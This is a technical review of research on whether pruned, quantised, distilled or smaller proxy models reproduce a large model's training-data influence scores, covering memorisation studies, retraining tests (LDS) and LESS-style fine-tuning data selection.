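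Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared groups of 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* One group kept all its weights, and the others had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of theirs pruned (removed) during training. An image counted as a *pruning identified exemplar* if a pruned group's most common prediction differed from the unpruned group's. At 50% pruning, accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but 2,193 of the 50,000 test images met this definition. At 90% pruning, accuracy was 72.6% and 5,136 images met it.

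These images were also hard for the unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of the whole test set. In a study with 85 participants, 20% of the exemplars had a wrong or inadequate label and 44% required distinguishing between very similar classes, compared with 9% of other images in each case. Hooker and colleagues concluded that pruning does the most harm on infrequent cases.

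Part of the disagreement is probably noise. Rounding the weights to 16 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points but produced 2,019 exemplars, more than the 1,819 at 30% pruning. Many of these images were probably near-ties that any new group of networks might classify differently. Noise also affects the results by class. At the 5% significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 classes should appear affected by chance, and the counts were 58 for 16-bit rounding and 68 for 30% pruning. The counts rose to 372 at 70% pruning and 637 at 90%, so the evidence for a concentrated effect is much stronger at high compression levels.

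### Memorised examples

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) offered an explanation for why results might be worse for rare cases. They define the memorisation of a training example as how much including it in the training set raises the probability that a network classifies it correctly. Its influence on a test image is how much including it raises the probability that the network classifies the test image correctly. They estimated both by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% subset of ImageNet.

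One study found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs covered 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had an effect that large. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, removing the training images in such pairs reduced accuracy on the 888 affected test images from 72% to 45%. The drop on these images accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%.

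Feldman and Zhang expected model compression to reduce memorisation. Dam, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of the Long Tail on Neural Network Compression*, looked for this effect on CIFAR-10. They estimated influence with 100 training runs for each of four architectures, but compressed only one, ResNet-56. They used group sparsity, which removes weights in groups, with several different loss functions. For each test image, they averaged the influence of all training images on it, then compared the test images that the full and compressed networks classified differently with the rest. For every loss function, the average was higher for the images classified differently, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

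This is weak evidence, and the average is a poor measure of memorisation. A training image that raises a test image's accuracy by 15 percentage points adds only 0.000003 to an average over 50,000 training images, while the averages in the study reached about 0.0001. The sampling design also pushes the average towards zero. Each network trains on about 70% of the images, and a correct prediction counts in favour of those images and against the rest. The two totals cancel, apart from chance variation in the subsets. The largest influence of any single training image would be a better measure.

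Feldman and Zhang give clearer evidence that a substitute model can match the original's accuracy but lose almost all of its memorised examples. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, and accuracy stayed at about 76%. But the number of memorised examples fell from 18,099 to 38, and most of the remaining high-influence pairs showed no visual similarity. The frozen layers had already learned from every example, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer removed little of its influence. Compression doesn't create this particular problem, since it arises from reusing layers trained on the full dataset.

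### What this could mean for influence rankings

The link from memorisation to influence scores is an inference that no published study appears to have tested. A memorised example has a large effect on a few queries and almost none on the rest. If compression removes that memorisation, the top-ranked training examples for those few queries may change while the average agreement between the original and compressed models' scores barely changes.

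A high rank correlation can hide a large error on an important example. Suppose a target ranks 1,000 source examples for a query, and the proxy moves the first to rank 500 but keeps the others in order. The Spearman correlation is still 0.9985, and the two lists share 49 of their top 50 examples, but the target's top example is missing from the proxy's top 50. Averaging over queries can also hide the queries on which the proxy fails. If the correlation is 0.95 for 97% of queries and zero for the other 3%, the average is still 0.92.

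If compression makes a model forget an example, the example could also rise in a gradient-based ranking, because poorly predicted tokens have larger gradients. If the correct token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.6, the gradient with respect to its logit becomes 40 times larger, and the example's TracIn scores may grow with it. Scores from the dense model's final checkpoint may understate the influence of a memorised text, because the text's gradient is so small by then. A difference between the two models' rankings therefore wouldn't show which one better reflects the effect of removing the text from the training data.

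Language models may also depend on a single source less often. Grosse and colleagues found no query for which one training sequence dominated. They plotted influence distributions for eight queries to their 52-billion-parameter model, and no sequence had an influence above 1. At an influence of 1, adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. The argument about memorised examples is therefore most plausible for queries that ask a model to recall rare text or an obscure fact.

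### Memorisation in compressed language models

Recent studies of language models measure memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it reproduces the continuation exactly. In *Bits and Memories* (2026), a Pythia model with one billion parameters kept about 95% of its capability after 4-bit quantisation but reproduced only a little over 70% of the sequences it had memorised.

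Pruning can reduce a model's recall of memorised text by damaging the model generally. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) compared targeted and random removal of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In one GPT-2-XL test, 473 memorised sequences remained after targeted pruning and 330 after random pruning. But random pruning also reduced the model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from 61% to 20%. A study of lost influences would need a similar control to separate the loss of particular memories from general damage.

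Distillation transfers very little of what only the larger model has memorised. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on one million web texts, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to imitate its output probabilities on the same texts. As a baseline, they also fine-tuned a model of the student's size in the ordinary way. The large model had memorised 1,955 texts that the baseline had not, and the student reproduced only 18 of them. The student still predicted new text slightly better than the baseline did.

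A distilled proxy may therefore be a poor tool for explaining why its teacher reproduces a particular text. The memorised texts were unusually predictable and easy to compress as files, unlike the rare, atypical examples in the image studies. Models of the same family tended to memorise the same texts. The teacher and the baseline had both memorised about 96% of the texts that the student memorised.

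Borkar and colleagues found no overlap between the texts that Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models of similar size memorised from the same data. Tokenisation may partly explain this, because each family splits text differently and the test's 50-token prompts and continuations therefore cover different stretches of it. In contrast, Feldman and Zhang found strong overlap in memorised examples and high-influence pairs between several network architectures on the CIFAR-100 image dataset. For questions about verbatim recall, a proxy from the same family seems safer than one from another family, though neither study compared gradient-based scores between models.

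### Influential text in small and large language models

Grosse and colleagues looked directly at which training sequences received the highest scores in models of different sizes. They computed curvature-weighted scores for models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million training sequences for most queries. The change they saw on the shutdown query, from shared words to shared themes, also appeared on several other kinds of query:

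| Query | 810-million-parameter model | 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant rejects a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | A passage that shares the phrase "race to the bottom" | A discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives |
| A joke answer about Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Texts with keywords such as "Nickelback" | Political satire, fake news and parodies |
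| A word problem about selling hair clips | A legal text about clips on a lift cable | A worked calculation about numbers of friends |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search program in another language |

They also tested influence across languages. For the shutdown query and a query about water, they took each model's ten most influential English sequences and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the queries. These sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, and their influence grew with model size.

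Simple facts and famous quotations were exceptions. For a question about how economists measure inflation, the top sequences for both the smallest and the largest model mentioned the Consumer Price Index. For quotations such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top 100 sequences contained near-identical passages at every model size. A small proxy is therefore more likely to mislead on queries about reasoning, role-play or translation than on queries with an obvious textual match.

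The small model may also overstate the influence of individual documents. For the five queries where the paper gives scores for both sizes, the sequence shown for the smallest model had between 2 and 27 times the influence of the one shown for the largest. This comparison is rough because the sequences shown were not always the highest-ranked.

Grosse and colleagues compared the model sizes only qualitatively and did not report rank correlations or overlap between them. They scored only the feed-forward layers and usually skipped sequences whose influence came from a few tokens. The choice of layers also matters. Within the 52-billion-parameter model, scores from the middle layers favoured abstract similarities, while those from the lower and upper layers favoured shared words. The experiment also used proxies, since a model larger than any of the four had written many of the answers. Grosse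 and colleagues say they are unsure how far their conclusions apply to that larger model.

Later work offers only limited support. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) found that shared tokens explained much of the influence in Pythia-2.8B, as one would expect for a small model. But this result comes from a single model size, and the paper reports that both its own method and EK-FAC perform poorly there. *Under the Influence* (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", more related grammatical structures appeared among the influential examples as the training data grew. The pattern might therefore depend on the amount of training data as well as model size, and a small proxy usually differs from its target in both. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) predicts that the influential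 examples for its 67-million-parameter model will change at larger scale but doesn't test this.

The main objection is that the lists of influential sequences could reflect approximation errors that vary with model size, since Li and colleagues found that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most settings. Such errors are unlikely to explain all of the change, because it is consistent across very different queries, but retraining without the listed sequences would be a much better test.

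### Why image classifiers look more consistent

Khaddaj and colleagues found that image classifiers of very different widths shared many of their most helpful and most harmful training images. The type of data may be one reason for the contrast with language models. Even a small image network can detect the shapes and colours that make two photographs alike, but a small language model may fail to represent a theme such as satire.

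But the task must matter as well as the type of data, because language models of every size gave similar lists for quotations and simple facts. In Khaddaj and colleagues' language experiments, changes in training data also affected small and large models similarly on the great majority of questions in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, but less consistently on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Classifying a photograph may be more like completing a quotation than answering a hypothetical question, because a close match in the training data is often enough.

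The methods also differ. Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK on image classifiers, while Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC and looked at only the top 20 of 10 million sequences, or 0.0002%. If two models' scores had a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the models would share about 64% of their top 5% but only about a quarter of their top 20. Real influence scores have heavier tails, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, two models' top sequences can look very different even when their scores agree closely overall.

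Neither comparison involves a compressed model. A pruned 52-billion-parameter model starts from representations that an 810-million-parameter model never had, so pruning need not make its influential sequences resemble the smaller model's. One could test whether it does by counting the words that each query shares with its top-ranked sequences before and after pruning.

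## Whether scores from small and distilled models predict retraining of the large one

Researchers have used retraining mainly to test distilled models and small models trained separately. Some experiments test influence scores, while others retrain a small and a large model on the same data, without scores, to see whether both respond in the same way. If they don't, even perfect scores for the small model would mispredict how the large one responds.

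### Small and large language models on the same data

Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, books or Markdown files. Selection algorithms assembled the other four, including one made of texts expected to hurt performance. Smaller models also trained on less text, so the smallest had 19 times fewer parameters than the largest but used 370 times less compute.

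For each of six test sets, the experiment measured how closely the small model's losses tracked the 760-million-parameter model's across the ten training sets. The correlation was generally high even for a proxy that used 175 times less compute. (The main text gives this proxy 57 million parameters, while an appendix describes an 80-million-parameter model that used 85 times less compute.) The smallest proxy also tracked the large model well on four test sets, but less well on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA. On HellaSwag and COPA, a test of cause and effect, some small models answered no better than chance, but their losses still correlated highly with the large model's.

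With only ten training sets, an observed correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. The training sets were also very different from one another, which makes a high correlation more likely. Suppose that the small model's losses equal the large model's plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation is 0.98 if the large model's losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the training sets, but falls to 0.45 if the training sets are more alike and the large model's losses have a standard deviation of only 0.05.

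In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison with more similar training sets. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 pretraining datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. Many of the datasets were variants of the same collection with different filtering or mixing. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether small models correctly predicted which dataset gave the 1-billion-parameter model higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and used roughly 2% of the large model's training compute. Eight methods that extrapolated from several small sizes did no better for the same compute.

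The results varied between benchmarks. Very small models could predict the better dataset for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, while HellaSwag required much larger ones. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, nothing did better than chance except partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter model itself. Some of these failures came from measuring accuracy. When Magnusson and colleagues instead ranked the datasets by the probability the small models gave to the correct answers, five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target's compute. This may explain why HellaSwag looked easy to predict in the experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues, who compared losses. Influence scores also estimate changes in loss, so poor agreement on accuracy is not strong evidence against them.

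Some errors are unavoidable because training is random. For some datasets, the standard deviation of the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy across seeds was up to two percentage points on most benchmarks. No proxy can reliably order two datasets whose true difference is much smaller than that.

### The role of the learning rate

Both experiments used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because developers normally tune the settings to the data they have chosen. The choice of settings can change which dataset looks better. With a 125-million-parameter GPT-2, the web dataset DCLM beat a more strictly deduplicated version at one common learning rate but lost to it at a slightly higher rate.

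A single training step shows how this can happen. Let $L_D$ be the loss on a training dataset $D$, $L_{\text{val}}$ the loss on held-out text, and $H_{\text{val}}$ the Hessian of the held-out loss. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the held-out loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla L_D+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla L_D^{\top}H_{\text{val}}\,\nabla L_D$$

The first term is the change that a TracIn score predicts. The second depends on curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose dataset A has a gradient product of 1.0 and a curvature product of 40, while dataset B has 0.9 and 10. At a learning rate of 0.001, A lowers the loss more than B does (0.00098 versus 0.00090). At 0.01, B lowers it more (0.0085 versus 0.0080).

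Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small model at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. They ranked 23 datasets with the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and compared the ranking with that of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model tuned separately for each dataset. At a standard learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, the two rankings differed greatly. At a much lower rate, given as $10^{-5}$ in the paper's text and $10^{-6}$ in a figure caption, the rank correlation exceeded 0.95. Wang and colleagues also prove that low learning rates preserve the order of datasets as networks become wider, but only for simplified networks with fixed random features.

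For normally distributed results, a rank correlation of 0.95 would mean that about 90% of pairs are in the right order. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 80% in *DataDecide*, because the datasets, outcomes and tuning all differ, so it doesn't show that the method is better. "Retraining the target" can mean keeping the settings fixed or tuning them again. Leaving out a few documents hardly changes the best learning rate, but replacing most of the training set can change it. A proxy might then correctly predict the result at fixed settings and still recommend the dataset that does worse after tuning.

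### From whole datasets to single examples

Two models can agree about whole datasets but disagree about single examples, because differences between examples average out. Suppose an example's effect on a model is the sum of its source's average effect, which is the same in both models, and an individual part that is unrelated between them. If the source averages have a variance of 1 and the individual parts a variance of 10,000, the correlation between the two models is about 0.0001 for single examples. Averaging over a million examples from each source reduces the variance of the individual part to 0.01 and raises the correlation to 0.99. A small model could therefore correctly rank Wikipedia above Markdown files as training data but be useless for deciding which Wikipedia article mattered.

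An image experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues comes closer to the level of single examples. They chose four CIFAR-10 test images and removed different parts of the training data for each. Some removals were random, and others were drawn from the images with the highest or lowest influence scores, the images most or least similar to the test image, or images of the same class. They then retrained two ResNet-18 classifiers, one a quarter of the normal width and the other twice the normal width. The wider model has about 64 times as many parameters as the narrower one.

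For each test image, the two networks' margins, which measure how strongly a network favours the correct class, were roughly linearly related across removals. So narrow and wide networks can respond similarly when groups of images are removed from the training data. But the experiment covers only four test images, and each result is an average over eight training runs. Some removals took out up to 75% of the training images in the test image's class, which would probably hurt any classifier.

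### Influence scores from narrower image classifiers

Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores on ResNet-18 networks of different widths, using the narrower ones as proxies for the widest, and measured how well the scores predicted the widest network's retraining outcomes. On ImageNet, the widest network's own scores had an LDS of 0.21, and every proxy's scores had an LDS of at least 0.19. The paper describes the smallest proxies as 1,000 times smaller than the widest network, although its parameter counts give a factor of about 750 (242,000 compared with 181 million). On CIFAR-10, LDS fell sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the widest network.

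The comparison used eight independently trained networks at each width, so no proxy benefited from averaging over more models. The networks also used μP, a scaling scheme that lets the same training settings suit different widths. The result therefore mostly reflects differences in width, and it may not hold for proxies that differ from the target in depth, architecture or training data.

Khaddaj and colleagues changed TRAK in a way that might have favoured the small proxies. The original method multiplies each training example's score by the probability the model assigns to wrong answers. They dropped this factor because it was often zero for confident networks, which reduced LDS. Wider networks are usually more confident on their training data, so keeping the factor could also have made their scores differ more from those of narrow networks.

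The narrowest ImageNet proxies keep about 90% of the target's LDS, but an LDS of 0.21 is low. Squaring it suggests that the scores explain only about 4% of the variation in the ranked outcomes. Some of the rest comes from randomness in training, which no score could predict, and some from the weakness of the attribution method. Small and large networks might agree on the part of influence that TRAK captures, such as strong visual similarity, and differ on the rest. Khaddaj and colleagues accept that better methods could show a different trade-off between proxy size and accuracy. The similar LDS values also don't show that the scores themselves agree.

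### Choosing pretraining data with smaller language models

For language models, the same paper tests selection utility and doesn't report LDS. It uses TRAK scores from GPT-2-style models with 125 million, 350 million and 760 million parameters. Each model scored 80 million candidate texts for their effect on SQuAD or LAMBADA. A new 760-million-parameter model was then trained on the highest-scoring texts, roughly 9% of the collection.

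Training on the selected texts gave much higher accuracy than training on random texts, whichever proxy produced the scores. Khaddaj and colleagues report that the gain dropped only when the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the target's. Losses on whole datasets still correlated well at a much larger gap, a factor of 175. The experiment covered only three proxy sizes and two tasks, so it can't locate the threshold precisely, but it suggests that ranking individual texts requires a proxy closer in training compute to the target than comparing whole sources does.

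Samples from the top and bottom of the SQuAD rankings give a rough idea of what kind of text scores well. In one set of samples, the helpful text for each model size contains questions and answers. But one of the texts ranked most harmful with the 760-million-parameter model also contains them, and other helpful samples include a list of printer models and a description of woodland plants. A few excerpts from a collection this large can't show whether the rankings agree.

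Training the 125-million-parameter model took about 34 times less compute than training the largest one, but the whole attribution process took only about six times less. Most of the compute went into calculating and projecting gradients for the 80 million candidate texts.

### Architecture and depth

Zhang and colleagues varied the proxy's architecture as well as its size. Their targets were a ResNet-9 classifier for photographs of cats and dogs, a Music Transformer that generates piano music, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, each trained on about 5,000 examples. For every proxy, they computed TRAK scores and measured the scores' LDS against 50 retrained copies of the target. The table gives the LDS for proxies trained normally and for proxies that also learned to imitate the target's outputs. The rows marked "same" use the target's architecture as a reference.

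| Target | Proxy | Parameters relative to target | LDS, ordinary training | LDS, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| | Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| | Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| | Narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
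| | Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| GPT-2 | Same | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

A much smaller proxy from the same architecture family can still be useful. With ordinary training, the narrower ResNet-9 keeps 88% of the reference LDS with a quarter of the parameters, and TinyResNet keeps 65% with 1.5% of them. The plain convolutional network has more parameters than TinyResNet but keeps only 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that matching the original model's architecture matters more than matching its size.

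That conclusion doesn't explain the whole table. ResNet-18 is a residual network like the target, yet its scores predict the target's outcomes less well than the plain convolutional network's scores do. The nine-layer Music Transformer has the right architecture but does far worse than the three-layer version. In all three cases where the proxy is deeper than the target, LDS is clearly lower.

Deeper proxies might respond to the data differently, or TRAK might work less well on them with these settings. Measuring how well each proxy's scores predict the proxy's own retraining would help separate the two explanations. If ResNet-18's scores reached an LDS of only about 0.1 on ResNet-18 itself, the low value in the table would be weak evidence of a mismatch with ResNet-9. Zhang and colleagues don't report this control.

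### Distilled proxies

Distillation raised the narrower ResNet-9's LDS from 0.2835 to 0.3124, close to the reference value of 0.3235. This was the largest gain in the table, but across all 15 proxies, LDS rose for eight, fell for six and did not change for one, with an average gain of 0.003. The table gives no standard errors, but the gains vary enough between proxies that this average can't be distinguished from zero.

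Zhang and colleagues checked that the distilled proxies' outputs on test data were closer to the target's than the ordinary proxies' outputs were. Distillation therefore worked as intended but didn't reliably improve attribution. This is consistent with the earlier example of two models that compute the same function but rank the training examples differently, and with the small effect of distillation on IProX's score agreement.

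The GPT-2 results provide a further test of distillation. DistilGPT2 is a distilled model in both columns because its developers trained it to imitate GPT-2 before this experiment. After ordinary fine-tuning, it reached 97% of GPT-2's LDS with two-thirds of the parameters. This is favourable evidence for distilled language models, but the experiment varied only the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show whether a distilled model can identify which pretraining documents shaped its teacher.

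### Scores from models that have not trained on the data

Influence scores can predict retraining to some extent even if the model that produces them was never trained on the data. Zhang and colleagues tested four attribution methods on randomly initialised networks, including a ResNet-9 and two simpler classifiers for handwritten digits. TRAK scores from these networks had an LDS clearly above zero, and averaging over more networks raised it. The influence function and TracIn did worse than TRAK but better than chance, and representer point selection was close to random.

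The outer-product formula for a linear layer suggests why this is possible. A layer's contribution to the score depends partly on $h\cdot h'$, the similarity of its inputs. In the first layer, these inputs are the raw data, so their similarity doesn't depend on training. An untrained network can therefore give high scores to training images that resemble the query, and some of these images do affect the retrained model's answer.

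For language models, the comparison used scores from GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on WikiText-2. Both sets of scores were tested against outcomes from fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. The scores from before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, slightly higher than the 0.161 for the scores from after. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on only the top 60% of training texts ranked by each set of scores, the two sets also gave similar results, and both beat random selection.

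A developer can therefore score fine-tuning data before doing any fine-tuning. But the result weakens LDS as evidence that a proxy is faithful. If a model that has never trained on WikiText-2 can match the fine-tuned model's LDS, a compressed proxy could do the same without preserving what the target learned from the data. A useful baseline would be a simple measure of text similarity without a neural network. If its LDS were also about 0.17, the GPT-2 experiment would provide little evidence about the proxies.

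### Pruned and quantised proxies

None of these experiments used a proxy made by compressing the target's own weights. A limited search of papers published since January 2025 found no study that computes influence scores on a pruned model and tests them by retraining the dense original, though one may exist. The search did not cover quantised proxies. The closest known test of those is the experiment by Ananta and colleagues on selecting fine-tuning data.

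The closest paper the search found was by Zhang and Amiri. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 news texts, ranked the texts by influence and retrained the model on only the most influential ones. They also removed influential images from a ResNet-9's training data and retrained it. Their method compresses gradients, not the model, so these tests don't show how pruning would affect the predictions.

We also can't infer how well a compressed model's scores predict retraining from the score agreement that Makni and colleagues measured. For Llama-3.2-1B with half its weights pruned, the TracIn rank correlation with the dense model was about 0.25. Suppose the dense model's scores had an LDS of 0.17 and the pruned model's scores were a mixture of those scores and unrelated errors. The pruned model's LDS would then be only about $0.25\times0.17\approx0.04$. But it could be much higher if the errors are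 related to the retraining outcomes. The results for GPT-2 before fine-tuning suggest that scores can differ from the target's and still predict retraining.

A first test on small models should not need much compute. Zhang and colleagues took the 50 retrained copies of each target in their experiments from the software library *dattri*. A researcher could prune GPT-2 or ResNet-9, compute new scores and compare the predictions with the outcomes from those copies, without retraining the target.

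## Whether data chosen with a proxy trains the original model as well

Researchers build compressed proxies mainly to choose fine-tuning data, so most tests measure how well the chosen data trains the original model. In these tests, a proxy scores every example in a large pool for its influence on a few sample questions from a benchmark. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the top 5% of examples and measure its accuracy on the benchmark's other questions.

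### The LESS procedure

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced this procedure for developers who have a few examples of a skill and a large, mixed collection of instructions and answers. The method has four steps.

1. Fine-tune the scoring model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. TracIn scores need checkpoints from training, but the training data is what the developer is trying to choose, so this warm-up run stands in for the real one.
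2. At every checkpoint, compute a gradient for each pool example and each query, and project it to 8,192 numbers. The gradients cover only LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices added to a frozen model. For Llama-2-7B, the adapters have less than 2% as many parameters as the model.
3. Average the query gradients within each subtask of the benchmark, and score each pool example by its similarity to each average. The example's final score is its highest score on any subtask.
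4. Train the target on the top 5%.

For one query, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$, and $\Gamma(z,\theta_i)$ is the update that the Adam optimiser would make for the source example. This differs from TracIn in using Adam's update instead of the plain gradient, and a cosine instead of an inner product. The loss is an average over the tokens of the answer, so short answers tend to have longer gradients. With an inner product, the method favoured short examples and the fine-tuned models did markedly worse.

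Xia and colleagues tested the method on about 270,000 examples from four instruction collections. They report that training on the selected 5% often beat training on the whole pool. They also found that small models could select useful data for larger models and for models from other families.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) repeated this last experiment with a wider set of proxies. It found that smaller proxies beat Llama-2-7B's own selection on three of five tasks when selecting larger amounts of data. But some proxies did poorly, and the amount of a proxy's pretraining text did not clearly predict how well it would select data.

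### Low-rank proxies compared with siblings

Chen and colleagues used a simplified version of LESS to test IProX, their method for building low-rank proxies. The pool was Dolly, which has about 15,000 instruction-response pairs, so the top 5% is about 750 examples. They warmed up each target model for one epoch, built the proxies from the warmed-up model, and scored each example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average query gradient. They then fine-tuned all of the target model's weights on the selected data.

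The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and TyDiQA (questions about passages in nine languages). The table gives the target's average score across the three, in percent.

| Target | Target's own selection | Sibling proxy | IProX, 30% compression | IProX, 50% | IProX, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 48.97 | 47.94 | 47.54 |
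| Gemma3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 47.06 | 46.53 | 45.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 65.32 | 64.42 | 64.18 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 61.62 | 60.79 | 60.43 |

Chen and colleagues report no random-selection baseline and no variation across seeds in the main text or the appendix, so readers can't calculate what share of the possible gain a proxy retains. For Qwen3-4B, the limited number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, while the whole row spans only 1.5 points. One configuration, Llama-3.2-3B at 70% compression, appears twice, with TyDiQA scores of 39.04% and 39.79%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from repeating the run.

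Chen and colleagues ran six more experiments of this kind, using curvature-weighted scores, selecting 1% or 20% of the data, or drawing on two other pools. In all ten experiments, the IProX proxy at 30% compression gave the highest average of the four proxies, followed by those at 50% and 70%, with the sibling last. Chance would produce this exact order in one experiment out of 24. Together, ten such results are very unlikely to be chance, even though six used Llama-3.2-3B as the target and all ten used the same benchmarks.

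However, the order mostly follows the size of the proxy. For three of the four targets, even the most compressed IProX proxy is larger than the sibling. Qwen3-4B is the only target with an IProX proxy smaller than the sibling, at 1.5 billion parameters against 1.7 billion. That proxy leads the sibling by 0.37 points, and by about two questions on BIG-Bench Hard.

The IProX proxies also benefited from tuning, and the sibling had nothing comparable. Chen and colleagues used benchmark results to choose how strongly to keep the proxy's outputs close to the target's. With the three other strengths they tried, the 70% proxy for Llama-3.2-3B averaged between 46.36% and 46.90%, below the sibling's 47.35%.

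The best evidence that preserving gradients matters comes from experiments that removed parts of the method. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influence-weighted SVD with an ordinary one, the averages for Llama-3.2-3B fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points and were below the sibling's at every compression level. Skipping the gradient-alignment stage lowered scores by about one to two points. These proxies are the same size as the full IProX ones, so the difference can't be due to size.

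### When a proxy's selection beats the target's own

In eight of the ten experiments, the 30% proxy's selection gave a higher average accuracy than the target's own. Fidelity cannot explain this, because a proxy that reproduced the target's scores perfectly would select the same examples and give the same accuracy, apart from noise in training. Accuracy also usually peaked at 30%, whereas if it depended only on fidelity, it would have kept rising as compression fell to zero.

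The peak may be partly noise, since ten fair coin tosses give eight or more heads about 5% of the time. But a less faithful proxy could also select better data. Influence scores rate each example separately, so the top 5% may contain many examples that teach the same thing. Errors in the scores can replace some of these with more varied examples.

Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They measured how different each selected example was from its nearest neighbour in the selection, and found more variety in the IProX selections for Llama-3.2-3B than in the sibling's. They don't give this measure for the target's own selection, so it is unclear whether variety explains why the proxies' selections did better than the target's.

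### Selections made with pruned models

Makni and colleagues ran a more informative test, with a random baseline and a direct measure of how much the selections overlap. They removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B with three pruning methods and followed the LESS procedure on a pool of 270,679 examples, training the adapters of all the scoring models on the same warm-up data. They used each model's scores to select 13,533 examples, then trained a fresh copy of the dense model on each selection. The table gives the rank correlation between the dense and pruned models' final scores, the overlap of their selections, and the trained models' accuracy on 1,080 questions from BIG-Bench Hard.

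| Target | Selected by | Rank correlation | Overlap with dense selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Dense model | 1 | 100% | 42.59% |
| | CACTUS | 0.638 | 47.20% | 41.57% |
| | ALPS | 0.594 | 44.07% | 40.46% |
| | SparseGPT | 0.587 | 39.70% | 41.67% |
| | Random | – | 4.45% | 39.81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense model | 1 | 100% | 49.54% |
| | CACTUS | 0.678 | 54.13% | 49.44% |
| | ALPS | 0.621 | 52.24% | 47.22% |
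| | SparseGPT | 0.598 | 49.60% | 46.02% |
| | Random | – | 4.94% | 48.89% |

About half of the examples chosen with each pruned model are also chosen with the dense model, roughly ten times the overlap expected by chance. CACTUS, which uses the curvature-weighted objective, has the highest overlap and rank correlation on both models.

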